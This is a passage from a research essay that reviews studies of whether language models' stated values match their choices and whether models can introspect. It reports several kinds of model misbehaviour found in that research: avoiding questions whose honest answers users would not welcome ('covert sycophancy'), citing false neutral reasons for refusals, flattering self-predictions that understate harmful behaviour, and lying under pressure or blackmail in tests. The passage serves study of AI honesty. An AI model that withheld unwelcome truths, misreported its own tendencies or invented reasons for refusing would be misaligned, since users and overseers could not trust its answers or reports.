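Another approach is to estimate goals and mistakes together. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had language models play three games in which each player's interest conflicts with the group's. A model that contributes little to a common fund might be selfish, or it might fail to look beyond the current round. The paper therefore uses a choice model with weights for the player's own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality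 and the environment, and separate parameters for kinds of imperfect choice, including discounting the future, planning only one step ahead, repeating the last move and choosing at random.

This combined choice model predicted new decisions better than one that assumed perfect planning. A version fitted to one game also predicted decisions in the others somewhat, as one would expect if it had captured something that affects the AI's choices in every game. But this does not overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Abels and colleagues assume a particular list of goals and mistakes that excludes the absurd explanations.

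Researchers can also measure a model's beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model to estimate how probable the relevant facts are, record its decision, and work out how it would have to value the possible outcomes for that decision to make sense. One could ask the reviewer how likely each café is to fail. If it answered 95 per cent for calm and distressed owners alike, a difference in belief about the café could not explain the missing warnings. The analysis then depends on a self-report, but one about cafés rather than the model's own values.

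### Choosing a task and then doing it

Most researchers who study model preferences ask models to choose between hypothetical outcomes. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead required 20 models from ten providers to carry out whichever task they picked. On each trial, a model received two options, named one on the first line of its reply, and then began the work.

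In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 40 or 80 numbers into Roman numerals. They chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative, like writing crossword clues, even when the tedious and creative jobs had outputs of the same length. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models. In another experiment, the models chose between professional tasks from different industries. They tended to favour scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate.

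The experiment that bears most on moral values used questions from Quora. The models chose between ten kinds of question, including explanations of concepts, relationship advice and ethical judgements. Nearly every model most preferred questions that the researchers had designed to elicit the sort of essay models write when free to choose the topic. All 20 models strongly avoided questions asking for an ethical judgement or a product recommendation.

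Wang and colleagues then broke 514 questions down into 15 features and estimated the effect of each with a logistic choice model. They report the effects in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one. The effects below are averages across the models. The last column, calculated from the Elo points, gives the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over one without it, other things equal.

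| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| The asker would probably not welcome an honest answer | −310 | 14% |
| The question is explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |

The aversion to unwelcome answers has a weight of about −1.8 on the scale used for the reviewer. Wang and colleagues call it "covert sycophancy" and suggest that training against open flattery may have hidden the tendency without removing it. A model no longer praises a bad plan, but it tends to choose a different topic.

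That name attributes a motive, but several motives could explain the choices. A model could avoid unwelcome truths to please people, to spare them pain, or because delicate answers often got poor ratings in training. The study measured which questions the models picked, not how honestly they answered them. Many honest people would rather not deliver bad news but do so when asked. The models were also drawn to questions with a distressed tone, so distress alone does not repel them. A reviewer with both tendencies might want to talk to the worried café owner but be reluctant to mention her rent.

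The aversion to ethical judgements must also be interpreted carefully. An agent can be reluctant to judge other people's conduct and still behave well itself. Developers may also have trained their models to stay neutral on contested questions, which would produce the same choices.

More capable models had more coherent preferences. If a model picks question A over B, B over C and C over A, its choices form a cycle and no ranking fits them. Such cycles were rarer in models that scored higher on a general index of capability (a correlation of −0.67), and these models' preferences were also stronger. The trend arises partly because several weaker models tend to pick options by their position, first or second. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the largest position biases, the correlation for Quora questions weakened slightly to −0.60, but the correlation for professional tasks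 weakened to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues argue that doing the chosen task gives the choice real consequences for the model, as paying out on a bet does for a person. This is true only if it matters to the model what it does next, and nobody knows whether it does. The design still improves on hypothetical questions, because the model actually acts, if only in a small way, when it picks a question and answers it. A dispositionalist needs little more than that to credit the models with preferences. Whether such a preference amounts to a value depends on whether the same consideration also affects what the model does in other situations, such as when it has no alternative question to choose.

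### Preferences that a model does not report

An *unarticulated preference* is a stable revealed preference that the agent does not report when asked. The aversion to unwelcome truths is a good candidate, since it appears across many questions and models. But Wang and colleagues did not ask the models about it, so their study cannot establish whether it is unarticulated. A model might say that it picks the question where it can help most. That would be partly true, since high helpfulness made a question more likely to be chosen, but it would omit the aversion, which had a stronger influence.

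The reasons models give for refusing come closer to an actual example. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to advise a user on which of two recipients should get a donation. The models refused more often when they ranked the recipients low, but they explained that they had to remain neutral or that giving is a personal decision. On a reading test in which correct answers would earn money for a recipient, models sometimes justified refusing by citing a rule against cheating, even when the pattern of refusals suggested that the recipient was the real reason.

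The same models could state these preferences, however, and readily ranked the recipients when asked. What they failed to mention was that the preference was affecting them on this occasion. Similarly, people in the experiments on helping and shopping often knew what they cared about but not what had influenced their behavior.

Showing that a model *cannot* report a preference takes more evidence than showing that it does not. A model might not report one because fine-tuning taught it to deny having preferences, or because it took the question to be about how a good assistant should behave. An experimenter would first need to establish the preference with one set of choices and confirm it with another. She would then ask about it in several ways, from "what kinds of question do you avoid?" to "which of these two would you pick?", and make clear that an unflattering answer is acceptable.

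She would also need to check that the model understands what she is asking about. Wang and colleagues' models seem to pass this check, because each model labelled the questions itself and tended to avoid those it had labelled as having unwelcome answers. The most telling comparison would be with the model's other preferences. A model might correctly say that it avoids obscene questions but deny, however she asks, that it avoids unwelcome truths. A general reluctance to talk about preferences could not explain the difference, but training to deny this particular tendency could. A correct answer would not show introspection, since the model might have read about the tendency. Self-prediction experiments address that problem by comparing a model's forecasts of its own choices with an outsider's forecasts of the same choices.

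### Where stated and revealed preferences agree

Mazeika and colleagues mainly study stated preferences. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the outcomes to balance out any bias towards one position.

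Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a relative of the logistic model in which an outcome's utility varies around an average from one occasion to the next. The probability of preferring x to y depends on the gap between their average utilities, divided by their combined spread. The choices of larger AI models fitted this model better, and their preferences formed cycles less than 1 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that AI models have developed value systems "in a meaningful sense".

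Coherent answers are weaker evidence than that suggests. A model that reproduced how a typical educated person would rank the outcomes would also be coherent, and it doesn't have to act on the outcome it names. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' answers in this way and predicted 94 per cent of the choices they had held back. But according to Wang and colleagues, when the same researchers used the preferred outcomes as incentives for better work, they found no reliable effect. The preferences could still be real, just as a conscientious lawyer can dislike a client and work as hard for him as for anyone else because she cares more about something else.

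Slama and colleagues found both patterns in one set of models. They ranked 72 possible donation recipients by each model's stated preferences, then tested whether those preferences affected the models' behavior in other tasks. The correlation between the ranking and the models' advice about which of two recipients to fund was between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 means the two orders are identical. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlation was at least 0.80.

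The ranking had much less influence on how well the models worked. On the reading test, two models were more accurate, by less than one percentage point, when a recipient they favoured stood to gain. One model was less accurate in that case, and two showed no pattern. On longer tasks with tools, the study detected no effect, although it was too small to detect a slight one.

The close match between a model's preferences and its advice is not very surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "which should I fund?" are nearly the same question, and a model can answer both from the same associations. The match still matters to the user, who may give her money to whatever the model prefers. Work on a task is different, because training rewards correct answers regardless of who benefits. Slama and colleagues suggest that this pressure may override the preference, or that the preference may be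 too shallow to affect anything beyond advice.

### Where they come apart

Chiu and colleagues compared what models say about 16 values with what they choose in 3,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system learns that another AI has been manipulating its test results. Exposing it would halt clinical trials that are helping terminal patients. Choosing to report the manipulation counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The researchers ranked each model's values by their wins and losses. They obtained the stated ranking by asking the model questions such as which of two named values is more important to uphold.

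The stated and revealed rankings were largely unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The negative signs mean little, because with only 16 values a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 in size to be clearly different from zero. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first when choosing. The revealed rankings were more consistent across contexts than the stated rankings were across wordings, which suggests the choices were not just noise.

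The gap may arise partly because an abstract question such as "Which is more important, privacy or truthfulness?" doesn't specify how much of either is at stake. In the logistic model, a choice depends on both the weight of each consideration and the amount at stake. Suppose an AI system gives truthfulness a weight of 2 and privacy a weight of 1, but the typical dilemma involves a huge breach of privacy, worth three units, and a small exaggeration, worth one. Privacy then scores 3 and truthfulness 2, so the system protects privacy 73 per cent of the time. A ranking based on how often the system protects each value would put privacy first, even though the system would be right to say that truthfulness matters more to it.

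The dilemmas are also hypothetical cases rather than choices that a model plausibly believed it was facing. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to a similar study. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labeled the values behind each action. Human raters mostly agreed with its labels, but a model may choose an action for reasons the labels don't capture.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of ten models and 47 people with their choices. Each filled in a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, power and benevolence, then chose among four courses of action in situations that people had described on Reddit. The average correlation between questionnaire and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. A gap of this size doesn't show that an agent has no values, because the same reasoning would imply that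 most of the people had none.

The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 or more, while some pairs of people chose in nearly opposite ways. This agreement may come more from the options offered than from deeply shared values. In one case, a mother is upset that her ex-partner will introduce their three-year-old to his new girlfriend at a party with a bouncy castle. She can insist on being consulted about all future plans involving the boy and new partners, suggest a meeting to review their agreement, dwell on how much fun the boy will have, or remind the father of family traditions. Most sensible advisers would suggest the meeting, whatever they value most. When one option is better advice than the others, an agent's choice of it is little evidence of how the agent ranks security against benevolence.

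Abels and colleagues also found that models' scores on 15 established instruments for measuring preferences about money, fairness and the environment did not consistently predict how the same models played their games. Those instruments often isolate one concern at a time, whereas a player in a game has to weigh several against each other.

### What forced choice does to the comparison

Many of these studies require a model to pick one of two values even if it has no preference between them. Its choice may then depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on professional tasks, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose a task were 257 times as high when the task was listed first. The researchers could estimate that bias and subtract it, but a forced answer still looks like a preference when the model is indifferent.

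In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated Chiu and colleagues' comparison of stated values with choices in dilemmas, using 24 models. When they let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the models did so at least 48 per cent of the time, and some always did. The researchers then discarded those answers and ranked the values by the remaining, decisive ones. These stated rankings matched the forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

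When the models could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, the correlation fell sharply, to near zero or below for many models. The revealed rankings were then based on only a few decisive choices. Mahajan and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the models' preferences are weak or depend on context. That seems right for some pairs of values, but "depends" is often the correct answer to a hard dilemma, and an agent that gives it may still have firm values.

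Forcing a choice distorts what models say about their values more than it distorts how they act, which is a good reason to let them abstain when they describe their values but not when they act. Someone who is asked whether honesty matters more than kindness can sincerely say that it depends. But the reviewer has to send the distressed user some reply, which either mentions the rent or doesn't. Even a request for more information leaves the flaw unmentioned for now.

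| Study | What models said | What they did | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slama and colleagues | Which recipients they prefer | Advised a user which of two to fund | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Slama and colleagues | Which recipients they prefer | Worked on tasks that would benefit a recipient | Tiny, mixed or undetectable effects |
| Chiu and colleagues | Which of two named values matters more, with no neutral answer | Chose between two actions in a dilemma | −0.12 and −0.32 |
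| Mahajan and colleagues | The same, with neutral answers allowed | Chose between two actions in the same dilemmas | About 0.7 for one model, up from 0.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | How closely descriptions of ten values fit them | Chose one of four actions in an everyday situation | 0.32, against 0.41 for people |

A model's stated values tend to match its choices closely when the question resembles the choice and the model has a definite preference to report. They match poorly when the question is about a value in the abstract, or when something else, such as training to do every task well, determines what the model does. Reminding a model of its stated values doesn't reliably help. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas, many models followed that ranking less closely.

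"Do you value honesty?" is therefore a poor question for the reviewer. Describing a frightened café owner and asking whether the reviewer would open with the rent or with marketing advice would be more informative. If it says the rent, but then opens with marketing advice in sixty of a hundred replies to such owners, the abstractness of the question can't explain the mismatch.

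## What language models can report about themselves

Suppose someone asks the business-plan reviewer how it would reply to a frightened café owner, and it correctly answers that it would probably open with marketing advice. That answer may be based on introspection, or only on the knowledge that AI assistants tend to go easy on frightened people, which anyone who has used a few of them could have guessed. The answer is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess, which is the same test Nisbett and Wilson applied to people.

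Some experiments test whether models can report lasting tendencies, such as how heavily they weigh one consideration against another or how often they give in to pressure. Others test whether models can report temporary states, such as which concept is active in the network while it reads a question. Values are lasting tendencies, so the first kind of experiment is more directly relevant to them, but the second comes closer to testing what most philosophers mean by introspection.

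### Privileged access and second-order computation

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions that an experiment must meet to show that a model introspects.

*Privileged access* requires the model to use information about its internal states that nobody could get from the text alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that failed this condition. One group of researchers found that, after writing a sentence, a model could identify its own *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. Another group then showed that the model was judging by the style of the sentence. When they asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and a different model that read the same sentence could guess the temperature just as well.

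*Second-order computation* requires the model to represent its own representations. Everything a model does depends on its activations, so a report can depend on them without being about them. A model that labels a film review as hostile uses its internal representation of the review's tone, but it is describing the review. To introspect in this strong sense, it would also need something like the thought "I am treating this review as hostile". Accurate reports alone can't establish second-order computation. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could be very accurate by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity gets too large, without monitoring anything as an internal state.

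This condition fits theories in which the mind uses an inner sense to scan its own states. Singh and colleagues accept that Carruthers's and Byrne's accounts require less. A model that fails the condition could therefore still learn about its values by interpreting evidence, which is roughly how Carruthers thinks people learn about theirs.

### Predicting an answer and naming a tendency

Much of the work on standing tendencies builds on two studies summarised in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). In one, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without responding to it. Each model then predicted its own responses better than other models could, which suggests privileged access. But a model could succeed by working out its response internally and then reporting some feature of it. This would tell the model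 what it was about to say, but not why.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a tendency, such as taking risks. The examples never described the models as risk-seeking, but the models described themselves that way when asked. Either they had some access to the new tendency, or learning to take risks had also taught them to call themselves risk-takers.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

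Plunkett and colleagues tested whether a model can report how heavily it weighs each of several considerations, which is much closer to reporting a value than giving a crude label such as "risk-seeking" is. They used 100 imagined agents, including Macbeth and Thor, and gave each agent one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos that differed in five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. A weight of −60 on ceiling height, for example, would make Macbeth prefer low ceilings. The experiment then had four steps.

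1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each agent, or 5,000 choices in all. The examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights.
2. Each model made 50 new choices on behalf of each agent. From these, the researchers calculated the weights that the model was actually using, with the same kind of logistic choice model as the one applied to the reviewer. These weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had largely worked.
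3. In separate conversations, the models saw further pairs of options and reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without saying which option they would choose. The researchers averaged ten such reports for each agent.
4. The researchers compared the reported weights with the weights behind the choices.

The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The models couldn't have worked out the weights from their own choices, because they made the choices and reported the weights in separate conversations. Common sense wouldn't have helped much either, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers asked the original models, which hadn't learned the agents' preferences, the same questions, the answers had almost no correlation with the weights.

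In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models to report weights accurately. They gave each model the correct answers for 50 agents and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the groups and repeated the process. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

A third experiment used 100 new agents, whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. When choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean, for instance, a model had to rely on what it already assumed about him. Training on the original agents also improved the models' reports about the new ones.

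| What the models reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights, as guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights that nobody had instilled | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights that nobody had instilled, after the same training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The third experiment seems the most relevant to values that a model acquires in ordinary training, but its results are the easiest to explain without self-knowledge. A model that assumes Valjean wants cheap food can use that assumption both to choose his cereal and to say what matters to him, and any other model with the same assumption could do the same. Plunkett and colleagues report the comparison with an outsider's guesses only for the instilled weights. The improvement after training is harder to attribute to common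 sense, although the training may have partly taught the models how to use the scale.

The models were also speaking for characters. A novelist can say what her hero cares about without revealing what she cares about herself. The comparison is imperfect, because the weights instilled for Macbeth did determine what the model chose for him. Still, whether the reports describe the model's own preferences depends on whether the model or the character holds them.

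Plunkett and colleagues also say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training the models to choose by certain weights may also have taught them to state those weights, just as training Betley's models to take risks may have taught them to call themselves risk-takers.

### Knowledge of assistants in general

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) centres on the comparison with outsiders. Blandfort and Pawar measured how models behave in nine tests and asked the models to predict the results. The behaviours tested include abandoning a correct answer when a user disagrees, lying under pressure, treating demographic groups differently, breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer, and blackmail. They tested nine models but list 12, because they ran three of them at two reasoning settings.

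Each test has several conditions. In the test of abandoning correct answers, each condition is an academic subject. The researchers measured how often the model gave in on questions from each subject, and the model predicted those rates. A high correlation between the predicted and measured rates would show that the model can identify the subjects where it is most likely to give in. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero. The reviewer's claim "I am always honest" would also score zero, because it makes the same prediction for calm and distressed users.

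Even a high correlation need not reflect self-knowledge. Suppose that typical assistants warn 90 of 100 calm users about a fatal flaw, 50 of 100 distressed users and 70 of 100 angry ones, while the reviewer warns 90, 40 and 95. If the reviewer described a typical assistant when asked about itself, its predictions would correlate with its conduct at 0.82, but they would miss how unusually frank it is with angry users.

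To separate these kinds of knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar kept the information the same and changed whom the question was about or who answered it. The table gives the average correlations with the tested model's behaviour.

| Information available | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model predicts its own behaviour | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model predicts what AI agents in general would do | 0.16 |
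| The model's record in other conditions | The model predicts its own behaviour | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other conditions | Another model predicts the first model's behaviour | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model predicts its own behaviour | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model predicts what AI agents in general would do | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
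| Other models' measured behaviour | The average of that behaviour serves as the prediction | 0.53 |

When a model had only a description of the situation, its report about itself was almost worthless. More information helped, but it helped outsiders at least as much. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance, so asking about AI agents in general was not clearly better than asking about the model itself. But a model with privileged knowledge of its own tendencies should do clearly better when asked about itself.

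Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions, made after seeing the exact items, with every other model's behaviour. The predictions fitted the model's own behaviour at 0.27 and the other models' behaviour at 0.25. In a related check, several models read their own records and one another's, and their own records helped them no more than the others' did.

Models predicted their own conduct poorly on the airline tests, even though Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97 per cent of the reliable variation there was specific to the individual model. Similarity between models, which would leave each with nothing distinctive to predict, therefore doesn't seem to explain the failure on those tests. Models did behave roughly alike on one other test, which measured how often they answer academic questions correctly, and almost all did poorly on the same subjects.

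The study does not rule out some self-knowledge. When models saw the exact test items before predicting their own behaviour, their predictions contained a little information that the average behaviour of other models did not, mainly in the tests of whether models show demographic bias or abandon correct answers. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, or the models may have noticed something in the items that does not affect other models. Larger models did no better at describing themselves, but the comparison was too imprecise to exclude a small improvement. The models might also have recognised some of the tests and behaved better than usual.

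### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself did change its answers in one consistent way. In the six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or nine points lower when they could see the exact items. They predicted higher scores for themselves on the test of academic knowledge, so they were not simply giving lower numbers to any question about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation, but they had predicted in advance that the models would understate harmful behaviour.

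The bias arises partly because models give different kinds of answer to the two questions. A model asked how often it would abandon a correct answer tends to reply that it would not, and gives zero. The same model estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant, and may mention that assistants are trained to defer to confident users. In a follow-up with six of the smaller models, 72 per cent of the individual answers models gave about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent of their answers about assistants in general.

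"I would not" may therefore be closer to a commitment, like Moran's avowals, than to a forecast. But someone deciding whether to rely on the reviewer needs a forecast, and an answer of zero in every condition doesn't help them predict where the commitment is likely to fail.

Models might also know how they behave and hide it. To investigate this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys about embarrassing conduct. They gave a model a list of behaviours and asked only how many of them it would engage in, so that it never had to admit to any particular one. Its answers revealed no more about its behaviour than direct reports did. This makes concealment a less likely explanation, but Blandfort and Pawar say their methods cannot fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

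### Training a model on its own record

Ordinary training does not reward a model for describing its own tendencies accurately, so developers could try adding such a reward. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models. They measured how often each model answered "yes" to many kinds of question and fine-tuned it to state those rates. They were most interested in a quirk that varies between models, the tendency to endorse a behaviour more readily when that means saying "yes" rather than "no". A model with this quirk might say yes both when asked if it would accept more power and when asked if it would turn more power down.

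After the training, the models predicted this quirk better, even for kinds of questions the training had left out. But the training also changed the quirk. The difference between the two rates of endorsement shifted by 0.27 in a Llama model and 0.05 in a Gemma model. According to Blandfort and Pawar, the Llama model's predictions now partly described how it had behaved before the training.

This happens because the same weights produce both a model's conduct and its description of that conduct. Suppose developers find that the reviewer warns 40 of 100 distressed users, and they fine-tune it to say so. Changing its weights might also lead it to warn 55, and its report would then be accurate only for the model before fine-tuning. The developers could measure and retrain it again, hoping that each round would change its conduct less until the description matched. Blandfort and Pawar did only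 one round, which was nearly enough for the Gemma model because its conduct had barely changed.

Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. In the test of demographic bias, the correlation between the Llama model's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. But predictions based only on other models' behaviour also improved by 0.13, because the Llama model had become more typical. Better self-knowledge therefore accounts for at most the remaining 0.09.

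What the models learned didn't transfer far, either. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training, in which a model predicts some feature of its next response, such as the second word. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46 to 74 per cent, but the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The researchers suggest that a model's activations already contain information about the response it is about to give, so training only has to connect that information to a report. The activations on any single occasion may not represent how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations. The researchers have not looked inside the models to test this hypothesis.

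### Injecting a concept

Researchers can check a model's report about a passing state only if they know which state the model is in. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created the state himself. He asked a model to talk about a word such as "bread", recorded its activations, and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, he added the bread pattern to the model's activations while it was processing the question.

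Lindsey wanted reports that were accurate, that depended on the injected state, and that the model had not inferred from its own output. He also wanted evidence that the model had recognised the state before putting it into words. Biasing a model towards the word "bread" could be enough to make it finish the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word. The same bias would not obviously make it answer yes when asked if it had noticed anything injected. Lindsey counts such an answer as indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, but says he did not demonstrate this directly.

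Even with the best choice of injection strength and location in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept and named it correctly in only about 20 per cent of trials. After an injection of "oceans", one reply denied that there was any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

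Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on why an agent acted. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say the word. Opus 4.1 called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model uses its earlier states to judge what it meant to say. It also shows that changing those states can make the model claim an intention it never had, much as people defended survey answers they had not given.

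### What a model detects

A model that detects an injection may fail to identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. When they injected concepts at the most effective location, the Qwen model detected the injection in 54 per cent of its coherent replies and the Llama model in 32 per cent. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any location.

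"Apple" made up 75 per cent of the Qwen model's wrong guesses and was also the Llama model's most common one. Both models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things rather than things similar to the injected concept. If they had partial access to the content, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "cake" for bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is odd and then make up what it is.

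Two further results support this. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, the Qwen model detected it about as often as when they let it continue. But for injections in the later parts of the network, stopping early made the model mention the right concept much less often. The correct names seem to have come largely from the continued injection, which pushed the model to talk about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald also put the concept word into the model's earlier reply, which helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection.

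The models also answered yes to some absurd questions. At one strong setting, the Qwen model answered yes in 29 per cent of cases when asked whether it felt as if it had hands, and in 16 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its detection rate at the same setting, so Lederman and Mahowald think some real detection remains. At many other locations in the network, the model was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

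Singh and colleagues ask whether the models detect changes to their activations at all. In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also made the model's state unusual, so a model could answer correctly by noticing anything out of the ordinary. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which they injected nothing and changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

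Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could tell real injections from ordinary trials, but they often classified the prompt-only trials as injections too. Singh and colleagues then asked the models to choose between "no intervention", "intervention in the prompt" and "intervention in the activations". Llama performed near chance and chose the activations too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed this harder test. The researchers could not test the Claude models in the same way, because only Anthropic can alter their activations.

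The prompt-only condition shows that these models do not reliably identify where an unusual state came from. But a prompt about being obsessed with bread does change a model's activations, so a model that reports an injected thought may have detected a real change and misidentified its cause. People also often know what state they are in without knowing why. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without identifying their source. They conclude that these experiments don't establish introspection, not that models lack it.

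### Why the results differ

The results on standing tendencies conflict less than the correlations of 0.54 and 0.04 suggest. Plunkett and colleagues' best evidence comes from preferences they had just instilled in models, which the original models could not guess. Blandfort and Pawar studied tendencies that models already had, and found that outsiders could predict them as well as the models could. Models may therefore be able to report some instilled traits that they could not report if ordinary training had produced them.

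This would make sense if fine-tuning on thousands of similar choices leaves a simple rule that the model can use both to choose and to describe its choices. A model's native tendencies come from a large and varied mixture of text and feedback, and developers may have trained its self-descriptions separately. This explanation is still a guess, because neither study compares a model that learned a trait through narrow fine-tuning with one that learned the same trait in ordinary training.

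The two studies also asked different questions. Plunkett and colleagues asked how heavily a model weighs an attribute when it chooses, while Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked how often it would do something. A weight influences every choice of the relevant kind, so the activations may contain a trace of it whenever the model considers such a choice, whereas a frequency describes many occasions. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the form of the question matters, because models did better when they only had to say which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour (0.22). The content may matter too, since a preference for low ceilings is not embarrassing to report.

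This gives some reason to hope that models could report values, which are more like weights than frequencies. But each of Plunkett and colleagues' agents made only one kind of decision, so the experiment did not test whether models can report broader tendencies. A model that can report how much Macbeth cares about quiet when he buys a condo may not be able to report whether he would also want it in a hotel or an office.

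The experiments on passing states provide even less evidence about values, because a model's present state is weak evidence of its lasting tendencies. The mechanism that seems to explain successful detection is also poorly suited to finding values. An injected concept stands out because it does not belong in the conversation. A value that has shaped a model's replies throughout its use is part of its normal processing, so a mechanism that detects only departures from normal would miss it. Lederman and Mahowald say that other mechanisms may be more important for knowing one's own preferences.

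These studies give some support to the sceptic's ignorance premise, that the model does not know it holds the value, but they do not show that models know nothing about themselves. If the reviewer is a typical assistant, what it has learned about assistants gives it many true beliefs about its own conduct. Some of those beliefs might qualify as self-knowledge if any route to knowledge counts. However, they would not come from introspection, and they would be wrong wherever the reviewer differs from other assistants.

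### What remains untested for moral values

These studies cover some morally important behaviour, including lying under pressure. In Blandfort and Pawar's test, the correlation between models' reports about themselves and where they lied was only 0.08, compared with 0.25 when they were asked about AI agents in general. When the models were shown the exact test items, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.37. Each correlation is based on only nine conditions, so the individual figures are uncertain. They also concern how often a model lies, not why it lies or tells the truth, so a model could predict its lies perfectly without knowing whether it cares about honesty or only about being caught.

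Another experiment seemed to show that models can report how they represent morality. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a model sentences about everyday conduct, such as a woman telling her baby that she hated it for crying. They trained a probe on the model's activations to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable conduct, and labelled each sentence according to the probe's output. After seeing some examples, the model could predict the labels for new sentences. Singh and colleagues object that it could do so just by judging the conduct described. They scrambled the moral labels before training the probe, so that its output still depended on the model's activations but no longer matched the morality of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

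Ji-An and colleagues also claimed that models could control these internal states. But a model can move its activations in a "moral" direction just by writing about something kind. Aoki and colleagues prevented this by making models repeat a fixed sentence while trying to raise a score based on their activations. The models raised the score in some settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

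Lindsey's injections also included moral concepts, and Opus 4.1 was best at recognising abstract ones such as justice and betrayal. But a model can have the concept of justice active without valuing justice, just as a swindler may think about justice during a trial without caring about it.

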